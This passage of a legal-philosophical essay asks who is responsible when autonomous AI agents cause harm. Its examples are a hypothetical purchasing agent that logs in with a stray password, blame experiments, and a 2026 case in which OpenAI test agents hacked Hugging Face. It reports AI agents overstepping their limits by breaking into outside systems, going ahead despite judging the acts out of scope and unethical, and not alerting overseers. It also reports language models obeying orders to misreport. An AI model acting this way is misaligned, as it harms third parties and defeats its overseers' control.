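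The same test applies to the purchasing case. Suppose there are two versions, one with a future agent that understands moral reasons and one with a mindless program that does exactly the same things. The vendor and the retailer each know the same facts, make the same choices and contribute the same amount to the loss in both versions, so by Kaiserman's principle each is equally responsible in both. But Premise 4 implies that they are less responsible in the first version, merely because the agent is responsible too.

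The best support for premise 4 comes from cases in which someone's deliberate act comes between a wrong and the harm. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss an example from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. One man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken near a forest. Just as the fire is about to go out, another man deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that only the second man caused the forest fire. This doesn't show that the second man's responsibility replaced the first man's, because many people would also judge the first man less harshly if a freak gust of wind had revived the fire, and nobody thinks the wind took over his responsibility. A vendor also has less of an excuse than the first man if part of its job was to prevent its agent from misusing passwords.

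### Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, who are computer scientists, propose a way to put a number on each party's responsibility, which makes it possible to check whether the total is fixed. If an act is a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the act becomes decisive, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it. An act that is not a cause scores 0.

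Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote was decisive, but if five of the other voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote would have been decisive. So *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate instead wins 6–5, *k* is 0 and each of the six voters in the majority scores 1, while the five who voted against score 0.

Now suppose the supplier lost money only because all three of these were true: the purchasing agent logged in, the vendor had not built a block against stray passwords, and the retailer had given the agent unsupervised access. Changing any one of them would have prevented the loss, so each party scores 1 and the total is 3. If the software were too simple to count as an agent, the vendor and the retailer would still score 1 each.

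The result is different if either of two failures would have been enough. Suppose a block works only if the vendor builds it and the retailer lists the off-limits systems, and neither company does its part. The vendor's failure becomes decisive only if we imagine the retailer had made its list, so *k* is 1 and the vendor scores 1/2. The retailer scores 1/2 for the same reason. The login was still necessary for the loss, so it scores 1.

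| Case | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 11–0 vote | 1/6 for each of 11 voters | about 1.8 |
| 6–5 vote | 1 for each of 6 voters | 6 |
| Login, missing block and unsupervised access all needed | 1 each | 3 |
| Login needed, and either company's failure enough | 1 for the login, 1/2 for each company | 2 |

Total responsibility is not fixed. One party's score can depend on what another did. For example, the vendor's score fell from 1 to 1/2 when the retailer's failure made the vendor's failure redundant. But neither company's score depends on whether the software that logged in was a responsible agent.

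These scores don't measure blame. The two assassins each score 1/2 if either bullet alone would have killed the man and 1 if it took both, though they intend to kill him in both cases. Chockler and Halpern say that their definition deliberately ignores intentions and the alternatives open to a person, and that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

They also recognise that the measure may overstate responsibility in large groups. Each member of the majority in a 100–99 vote scores 1, the same as a lone voter who wins an election 1–0, but might reasonably feel less responsible. Halpern was working on an alternative based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add across every possible order of joining. If only the vendor and the retailer count as contributors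 and both were necessary, each gets 1/2. If the purchasing agent counts as a third, each gets 1/3.

The Shapley value does behave as premise 4 says, but it does so because it always divides a fixed total, whatever is being divided. Counting whoever left the password lying around as a fourth necessary contributor would cut everyone's share again, to 1/4, without changing anything the vendor did. A fixed total is a sensible assumption for dividing a bill, but applying it to blame assumes what premise 4 is supposed to establish.

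### Blame as expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure for blame, which takes account of what a party believed before acting. It is the average of the degrees of responsibility in all the situations the party thought possible, weighted by how likely the party thought each one was:

blame = Σ (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but if each man thinks there is a one in ten chance that the live bullets are his, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The degrees of blame add up to 1 only because of what the men believe. The total blame would be 10 if every marksman were certain that he had the live bullets, and 0 if every marksman were certain that he had blanks.

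The same calculation applies to the vendor's decision to release the purchasing agent without a block. The next table uses invented probabilities. The first set is for engineers who think there is a 10% chance that the agent will use a stray password, and the second is for engineers who have watched it do so in 30 of 100 test runs.

| Situation the engineers think possible | Vendor's degree of responsibility | Probability without tests | Probability after tests |
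|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves the password alone | 0 | 70% + 20% = 90% | 70% |
| The agent uses it, and a block would have stopped it | 1 | 6% | 18% |
| The agent uses it, and the retailer's failure was also enough | 1/2 | 4% | 12% |

Without the tests, the vendor's degree of blame is

0.06 × 1 + 0.04 × 1/2 = 0.08

and after them it is

0.18 × 1 + 0.12 × 1/2 = 0.24

The vendor's blame triples because its engineers know more. The calculation does not depend on whether the agent is itself to blame. The figure of 0.24 also does not mean that the vendor has 24% of the blame and somebody else has the other 76%.

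A vendor could try to keep its score low by never running the tests. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar problem with a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is 0 if it is based on what he believed, but high if it is based on what he should have known. A lawyer for the patient's family would argue for the second standard.

On this measure, greater autonomy could lower a company's blame by making a harm harder to foresee, without transferring any blame to the agent. It could also raise the company's blame if its engineers released an agent they knew was unpredictable.

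### Why damages are different

Several acts can each be necessary for a harm, several people can each owe a full explanation of it, and several people can each deserve all the blame that their own knowledge and choices justify. Adding the purchasing agent to any of these lists would not by itself reduce anyone else's responsibility. Punishment is not a fixed sum either, since a judge does not halve a burglar's sentence because the burglar had a partner. People may still treat blame as a fixed sum when they assign it, which is a question for experiments.

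Compensation is different because the loss is a definite amount. If the supplier lost $90,000, it should not collect $90,000 from the vendor and another $90,000 from the retailer, even if both are fully to blame. Once the supplier has its money, the two companies are dividing a fixed $90,000 between them, so if one pays more, the other pays less.

Even so, each company may owe the supplier the whole amount. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at Ned's $100 bottle and hit it at the same moment. Under joint and several liability, a standard principle in American law on civil wrongs, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. Other rules make each party pay only its own share, which a jury may set as a percentage.

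The choice between these rules matters most when one of the parties is an AI agent with no money. Suppose a court could assign 30% of the responsibility to the purchasing agent. If each party paid only its own share, the two companies would pay $63,000 between them and the supplier would be $27,000 short. If the companies were jointly liable for the whole loss, they would pay $90,000 whatever percentage the court assigned to the agent.

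## How people's blame changes with an AI's autonomy

In American civil cases, juries often set each party's percentage of fault. Developers and deployers could therefore benefit if ordinary people believe premises 3 and 4, even if those premises are false. Psychologists have studied what people believe by giving them short fictional cases, called vignettes, and asking who is to blame.

### The bank-hacking experiments

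Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran the experiments that come closest to the purchasing case. In all five of their studies, someone or something hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Participants from the UK and the US rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how far each party caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They rated each party separately, so they could blame one more without blaming another less.

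In the first study, 50 people read that a user called Henry Brown had asked a general-purpose AI to "generate money quickly", and that the AI had decided by itself to hack bank accounts. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. When they explained their ratings, about a quarter of the answers mentioned intent or foreseeability, and a fifth mentioned autonomy.

The second study varied only the AI's autonomy, not other dimensions of agency such as efficacy and generality. In one version, Brown tells the AI to hack the bank. In another, he asks only for money, and the AI chooses how to get it. In the last, he asks for nothing. He tells the AI that he has political ambitions and wants to raise campaign funds, and the AI decides that getting money would increase its own influence on society.

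| What the AI decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor means | 47 | 87 |
| The means | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the means | 73 | 49 |

Blame shifted at the first step and then stayed about the same. Ratings of causation and foreseeability followed the same pattern. Just over 50 people read each version, so the study could have missed a difference of about ten points between the last two rows, but not one as large as the first shift. People apparently cared much more about who had decided to break the law than about how many other decisions the AI had made.

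The first step also changed Brown's own conduct. He went from committing a crime by ordering a hack (the vignette calls him "malicious") to merely asking for quick money. His blame may have fallen by 37 points because he had done less wrong, not because the AI had more autonomy. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a version in which Brown hopes the AI will break the law but leaves the choice to it.

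Brown's rating of 49 is harder to explain, because he had asked for nothing. Some participants may have suspected him of more than the story described, and others may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure. The ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 points.

### The same act by a person and by an AI

In the third study, the human and the AI swapped roles. In one version, the AI tells Brown to hack the bank and he does it. In the other, it tells him only to make money quickly, and the hack is his own idea. The next table shows the blame ratings from the second and third studies.

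| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out an order to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack when asked for money | 94 | 74 |

Participants blamed the human more than the AI in every role. The gap was widest, at 40 points, when the human or AI was following an order, and narrowest, at 20 points, when the human or AI had thought of the crime. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI has little freedom to refuse an order, whereas a person could say no. The figures fit that explanation, but Carro and Lagnado did not ask participants how much control they thought the human or AI had.

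The results give some support to premise 3 as a description of what people believe, since people blamed an AI that chose the crime 27 points more than one that followed an order. But they did not treat the AI that chose the crime as equivalent to a human who made the same choice.

### Adding a developer, or splitting the software

The fourth study added the AI's developer. In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer knew from its tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the hack, the developer had not tested it properly, and Brown had left it unsupervised to go grocery shopping.

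| Version | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack, no developer in the story | 87 | 47 | |
| User orders the hack, developer in the story | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chooses the hack, no developer in the story | 50 | 74 | |
| AI chooses the hack, developer in the story | 36 | 68 | 82 |

The developer got slightly more blame when the AI chose the hack than when it was ordered to, though the difference could easily be chance. If people believed that responsibility passes from developers to more autonomous AI, the developer should have got less. The result is also surprising because failing to test a product properly seems less bad than knowingly releasing a dangerous one. However, only the version with the order included a malicious user, who may have drawn some of the blame away from the developer.

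When the AI chose the hack, adding the developer to the story lowered the user's blame from 50 to 36, even though the user was now also at fault for leaving the AI unattended. The AI's rating barely changed. If people shifted blame between parties, they seem to have shifted it between the two humans. The evidence is modest, because the fall in the user's blame only just reached statistical significance, and there was no such fall when the user had ordered the hack.

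In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. When the AI chose the hack, people gave the tool 79, the model 70 and Brown 28. In the second study, people gave him 50 for the same actions. Splitting the software into two parts lowered his rating more than adding a negligent developer did. When he had ordered the hack, the split made little difference.

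Participants also blamed the tool more than the model that directed it. In a real AI agent, the language model normally makes the decisions, so participants were probably blaming the component closest to the loss. If jurors do the same, the retailer's lawyer would have a reason to describe the purchasing agent as having as many parts as possible.

Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that their findings may not extend beyond the UK and the US, and that people's answers to a questionnaire may differ from what they would actually do. Participants did not hear evidence, question witnesses or have to defend their ratings to other jurors. All five studies also used the same crime.

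They also argue that their results go against the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still blamed humans when the AI acted autonomously. That conclusion goes too far, because people can be eager to blame someone who doesn't deserve it.

### Why other experiments disagree

Researchers have variously reported that people blame machines more than humans, less than humans, or equally. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who else is involved in the scenarios that participants judge.

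Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, described cars with a main driver and a second driver who could step in, either of which could be a human or a machine. In each story the car kills a pedestrian. If the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved, people rated a human second driver at 87 out of 100 and a machine at 84, practically the same. (These figures average ratings of blame and causation.) If both drivers failed to avoid the pedestrian, the machine did better:

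| Main driver | Second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |

Participants blamed the machine less when a human shared the mistake, but they blamed the human about as much as before. They rated the two as equally competent, so perceived competence cannot explain the difference. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would be too lenient on carmakers after such accidents. But the difference in blame disappeared when the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five, perhaps because it was less clear which choice was a mistake.

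Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, told people about a single driver, either human or machine, and found that people blamed the machine more for the same mistake. Both got less blame in difficult situations. Participants thought machines were more likely to make mistakes, which counts against the explanation that they blamed the machine more because they had expected more of it. Franklin and colleagues think people may hold machines to a higher standard, but their data neither confirm nor rule this out.

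The presence of a second driver explains only part of the conflict between the two papers, because Awad and colleagues also described cars with only one driver. When that driver failed to swerve, a human and a fully autonomous car were both rated 76. The difference Franklin and colleagues found was small and may depend on the particular stories.

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) also used a story with only one possible culprit, but participants blamed the machine less. In the story, "Jarvis" uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions. Participants also learned whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether people fell ill or heavy rain diluted the pollution in time. Whether Jarvis knew affected blame far more than what kind of agent Jarvis was, and participants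 were about as willing to say that the robot "knew" as that the employee did.

Stuart and Kneer also found that people blamed the robot less when residents fell ill than when nobody was hurt, whereas they usually blame humans more for worse outcomes. Their favoured explanation is that after a serious harm, people look for a human who is really responsible. If this is right, people would blame an AI least in the cases that reach court. But the difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it did not, so the finding needs to be replicated.

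Blame also depends on how human the machine seems. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier finding by Kim and Hinds that a robot that behaved autonomously got more of the blame or credit for a result, even if its autonomous behaviour had not directly contributed to it. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether seeing a mind in an AI affects how much people blame it. One group read about an AI that gave people of high status priority for COVID-19 vaccines, and another read the same story about "Tay", a tall 30-year-old AI who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog. Tay got more blame, 3.0 against 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7.

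Joo's three studies are most useful for showing how much the results depend on how researchers ask about blame. In two of them, participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI and various humans. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. In one of these studies, they gave the AI 10% instead of 6% and the company 23% instead of 29%. In the vaccine study, which used separate scales, the company's blame did not fall, and for Tay's developer it was slightly but not significantly higher. When dividing responsibility, people may have blamed the company less only because the shares had to total 100%.

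The format also makes it misleading to compare raw numbers. An AI given 74 points out of 100 in the bank case looks far more blameworthy than one given 6% or 10% in Joo's studies, but people in the bank case could give the AI a high score without assigning less blame to anyone else.

### Vague goals and cheating

An AI that chooses the means could also affect how people behave before any harm occurs. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make more money by overstating the rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways, and the proportion who stayed honest depended heavily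 on the method.

| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment let people choose whether to delegate, and those who delegated behaved in nearly the same way. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. It is much easier for people to overlook their own cheating when they turn a dial towards profit than when they write "if the roll is 1, report 6".

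The figure for the dial includes partial cheats, and Köbis and colleagues counted anyone who set it even one notch away from full accuracy as one. People also usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language rather than with a dial. When participants wrote their own instructions, only about a quarter said they had asked for any cheating, and in the die task they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked human helpers. A retailer that types "cut supply costs" falls between these two cases, because it uses ordinary words but gives only a goal.

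When ordered to cheat as much as possible, human helpers obeyed roughly 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) obeyed about 95% of such orders in the die task and about 60% in a second task, which involved hiding income from a tax that went to the Red Cross. The most effective remedy was to add a sentence to the user's instructions that flatly prohibited misreporting. The four models are now old, so these rates may not hold for current agents. The dial results don't depend on these models, because that experiment used a simple algorithm.

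Other experiments show that delegation does not always make people less considerate. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that delegation made behavior more prosocial in a game about a shared risk. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), people behaved about as considerately when someone had chosen to hand a decision to a language model (a score of 0.53) as when the model had taken over at random (0.55). Neither result directly contradicts Köbis and colleagues, because neither concerns people who can profit by giving a machine a vague instruction to lie.

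Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that such an instruction might also protect the person who gives it, because the user got 87 for ordering the hack and only 50 for asking for money. But their participants had no reason to think that Brown secretly wanted a crime. They might have been much harsher on somebody who kept his request vague so he could deny responsibility later.

### What a court could learn from the ratings

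Courts can use experiments like these to anticipate mistakes that jurors may make. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as one in which an AI deletes a company's data. Each person judged two cases and divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. Of those who passed the comprehension checks, 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

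Three participants had given the same answer in a case about a leaked manuscript, but they reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant who gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Participant who raised every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Participant who started afresh | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

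The last of these would reduce what the victim could recover. For a $100,000 loss, if the law deducted the victim's own share of the fault, the maximum would fall from $90,000 to $75,000. The deployer would also have less fault than it did when the AI shared it.

In 73% of the answers that blamed the AI, participants moved some of its share to the victim or the user. Most of those participants kept the other parties' shares roughly in proportion, but in 27% of cases the victim or the user got more than a proportional split would give them. Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage. Whether it is unfair depends on whether the deployer should answer for everything the AI does, a view they describe but don't fully endorse. A judge could still reduce the risk of leakage by telling jurors at the start that the AI cannot bear fault, so they never assign it a share.

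Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and seeing a mind in the AI systems that participants used every day. Joo had found a clearer link, but had asked whether participants saw a mind in the AI in the story. A lawyer who gives the defendant's software a name and a personality might therefore influence a jury even if the jurors don't normally see a mind in software.

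Ratings are much less useful for deciding who is at fault in a particular case, partly because they are not percentages. When the user ordered the hack, participants gave the user 88 points for blame, the AI 49 and the developer 78. The developer's points are 36% of the total of 215, but no participant said that the developer bears 36% of the fault, and Joo's results suggest that people answer differently when the shares have to add up.

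An average also doesn't show how much people disagree, and a real jury would discuss the case before deciding. Most importantly, participants took the facts from the story, whereas the parties in a trial usually dispute them. Participants gave the developer 81 out of 100 for foreseeability when they read that its tests had revealed the danger, and 62 when they read that it had done too little testing. If the supplier sued the vendor, the court would have to find out what the vendor's tests had shown.

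## Criminal and civil intent when an AI agent acts unasked

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems without anyone at OpenAI telling them to. This was similar to the purchasing agent's login, but on a much larger scale. Hacking laws generally punish people who break in intentionally or knowingly. When software decides on its own to break in, the company behind it can argue that no person intended the break-in or knew about it. That argument sounds more plausible the more the software decided on its own.

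### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It was not testing whether they could breach another company, according to *The Hugging Face Breach*, an account by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and on a stronger, unreleased model. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) adds that OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for the test.

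The agents attacked Hugging Face around 11 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and, as the broadcaster KQED reports, counted more than 17,000 automated actions. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack.

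Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued in November. Neither case has gone to trial, so the complaints' claims about what OpenAI knew are still allegations.

LASST based much of its account on reports by METR and OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), some agents had reasoned that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", and another had described the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking", but they went ahead without alerting anyone. If a human employee had left notes like these, a prosecutor would have strong evidence of intent.

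### Why nobody seems to have committed the crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking in the United States. Cohen and colleagues identify four provisions that might apply, each with its own requirements for the defendant's state of mind.

| Offence | What the defendant must have done | State of mind about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Taking information | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorization | None required |
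| Computer fraud | Knowingly accessed a computer without authorization | Intent to defraud |
| Sending harmful code | Knowingly caused its transmission | Intent to cause damage |
| Reckless damage | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorization | Recklessness |

Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, has no doubt that a person who knowingly used an undiscovered flaw to enter another organisation's systems would be breaking this law. The firm finds the question harder when the intruder is an AI agent. The difficulty can be put as an argument:

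1. The offence requires someone to access a computer intentionally.
2. No person intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.
3. The agents cannot commit an offence, because an AI is not a legal person.

Conclusion: nobody committed the offence.

This is a responsibility gap in criminal law, and it is the best legal support for the idea that autonomy reduces human responsibility. The people lack the intent that the offence requires, and they are more likely to lack it when they leave more decisions to the software. This argument does not depend on the fixed-sum premise, because the agents do not reduce anyone's guilt by taking a share of it.

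Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could use the reckless-damage offence to avoid the problem of intent. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards of a highly capable model, set it to exploit software flaws, and left it some connection to the outside world, which might well be reckless. But under this offence recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, and a company can recklessly risk its agents breaking in without intending them to.

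The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues offer support holding a defendant to account for unintended damage after intended access. Both have the same weakness, because OpenAI's position is that even the access was unintended. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. He had not meant to cause damage, but he had written the program to get into other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court accepted that a car owner had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update, which Porsche had sent on purpose, caused unintended damage.

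President Trump's executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order may make prosecution more likely, but an executive order cannot change what the statute requires a prosecutor to prove. When Cohen and colleagues wrote in August 2026, no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

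### The company as the one who caused the access

A person can be guilty of a crime that someone else physically carries out. Federal law treats anyone who willfully causes a criminal act as though they had done it themselves. Courts have long convicted adults who send a child to steal for them, treating the child as an innocent agent. So an engineer who told the agents to attack Hugging Face could not escape criminal liability by pointing out that the software carried out the attack.

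These rules defeat the first premise as stated, because the defendant need not be the one who accesses the computer. They give a prosecutor only limited help, though, because whoever causes the act must still have a guilty state of mind. Someone who sends a child to steal has one, because they want the goods, but an engineer who sets a hacking test may want only a test score.

California's hacking law, Section 502 of the Penal Code, is broader. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes access to it. Knowledge is easier to prove than intent. A pilot who takes off at midnight knows that the noise will wake people but doesn't intend to wake them. LASST built its case on Section 502. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit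 following Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI would struggle to deny that it caused the access in some sense. It chose the models, the task and the safeguards, and California's AB 316 prevents it from using the agents' autonomy as a defense. It could much more easily dispute that it acted "knowingly".

### What the company knew beforehand

Before the attack, OpenAI could have known that its models were able to hack, that its agents had previously got out of the test environment, or that they were entering Hugging Face's systems. It plainly knew that its models could hack, because that was what it was testing. But the hacking statute most naturally requires knowledge that the agents were entering Hugging Face's systems.

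LASST's most useful evidence concerns the week before the attack. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST alleges OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. If the people who restarted the tests knew what the agents had been doing, the attack was not a complete surprise. The retailer would be in a similar position if it found the purchasing agent's login in the morning logs and let the agent run again that night with the same access, because it could hardly claim that a second login was as unexpected as the first.

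Even then, OpenAI would have known of a risk and not of an attack on a particular company. The numbers can make this distinction look thin. If each of *n* agents has a probability *p* of breaking into some outside system, and they act independently, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each of 700 agents independently has a 1% chance of breaking in somewhere, the chance that at least one does is 99.9%. (The real agents worked together, so this is only an illustration.) A company running that many agents might be practically certain that one of them would break in somewhere, while thinking it very unlikely that any given agent would. It is doubtful that this counts as knowledge. A construction company that builds enough skyscrapers can be nearly certain that a worker will die on one of them, but nobody regards it as having knowingly killed him. Prosecutors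 would probably do better to call such conduct reckless.

Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a defendant is willfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Failing to read an agent's logs is careless, but turning them off for fear of what they might reveal would be willful blindness. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had got out. Whether it ignored or missed them could decide a case under the hacking statute, because someone who missed the signs was at most negligent, while someone who noticed and ignored them may have known enough to be liable.

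### Looking to the programmer's knowledge

Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) whose knowledge counts when software acts alone. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a trading program on it. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside market prices. B2C2's program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when the market was too thin to set a price. It sold about 309 ether at that price, roughly 250 times the going rate, to customers whose positions the exchange was automatically closing.

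Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. One of Quoine's defences was that the trades were invalid because B2C2 had known that the buyers were making a mistake. But no one at B2C2 had been watching the trades, so the majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer who had chosen the fallback price, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept such a price, and whether he had set out to exploit that. He had chosen the price to protect B2C2 when market data ran short, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

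*Quoine* was a contract case, not a criminal one, and the majority relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that it did only what its programmer had told it to do. A programmer typed the figure of 10 in that case, but nobody at OpenAI typed an instruction to attack Hugging Face, so a court that looked for such an instruction would always find in the developer's favour. *Quoine* would be more useful if the court asked instead what the engineers knew about how the models tended to behave. The majority's time window would also help, because it would let a court take into account what engineers learned from tests after building the system and before the harm.

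Lord Mance's approach would be harder on companies. A court would judge the event by how it would look to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances, so a company could not benefit from having nobody watching.

### Intent by an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, take that idea much further. They think AI systems have no intentions, and that the law should stop looking for any. Courts could instead use objective standards, such as presuming that an agent intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or asking whether the people who design and use the system took reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin argue that a company should not be able to reduce its legal duties by replacing a human employee with a program.

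That argument is strong in the Hugging Face case. If 700 of OpenAI's security staff had broken into another company over a weekend, a court would not have made OpenAI's liability depend on whether they could form intentions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* discusses a related approach, under which an AI agent violates the law if a human doing the same thing would. On this approach, the login to Hugging Face's systems was a violation, whatever was happening inside the model.

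But showing that a violation occurred doesn't explain why OpenAI should answer for it, and a presumption about the agent's intent doesn't establish what any person at OpenAI intended. A presumption about the company's intent would also meet a constitutional obstacle in a criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of voluntary acts. The jurors might have thought the defendant had to disprove intent, when the prosecution has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

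Ayres and Balkin's main examples, defamation and copyright, come mostly from civil law, and their proposal works best there. If a civil court asked only whether the attack was foreseeable and whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions, it would not need to find that anyone acted with intent.

### Whether the agents themselves intended it

Ayres and Balkin may be giving up on the agents' intentions too early. Computer scientists have proposed definitions of intention that an AI system could meet. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use a simple idea: you intended an outcome if you would have had no reason to act as you did had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In simplified form, an agent that does *a* intends to affect the outcome *O* if

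E[*u* | *a*] ≤ max<sub>*a*′ ≠ *a*</sub> E[*u* | *a*′, with *O* as it would be under *a*]

Here *u* is the agent's utility, E is the expected value according to the agent's own beliefs, and *a*′ stands for the other actions the agent could have taken.

Suppose the purchasing agent cares only about savings and its own effort. Typing in the stray password takes 1 unit of effort and saves 10, for a net gain of 9. Comparing other suppliers saves 4 and, for simplicity, takes no effort. The agent uses the password because 9 is more than 4. The table shows what happens when one outcome at a time is guaranteed.

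| What would happen anyway | Value of using the password | Value of not using it | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the supplier's system | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| Lower prices in the system | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| The supplier's loss of profit | 9 | 4 | No |

On these numbers, the agent intended to access the system as a means of lowering the prices, because it would have had no need to use the password if it were going to be inside the system anyway. The supplier's loss was a side effect, because the agent would still have used the password even if that loss had been certain to happen anyway. The CFAA draws a similar distinction between intending the access and intending the loss.

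An agent can also have two aims. If it wanted both to lower the prices and to copy a customer list, guaranteeing only the lower prices might not stop it from logging in. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow several outcomes to be guaranteed together, but no more than necessary.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops a similar definition and uses it to infer the intentions of language models from their behaviour. An expert could apply the same idea to the Hugging Face attack. According to Lotz, LASST alleges that OpenAI gave its agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. If copies of the agents stopped attacking when given another way to complete the tasks, that would be evidence that the original agents broke in to complete them.

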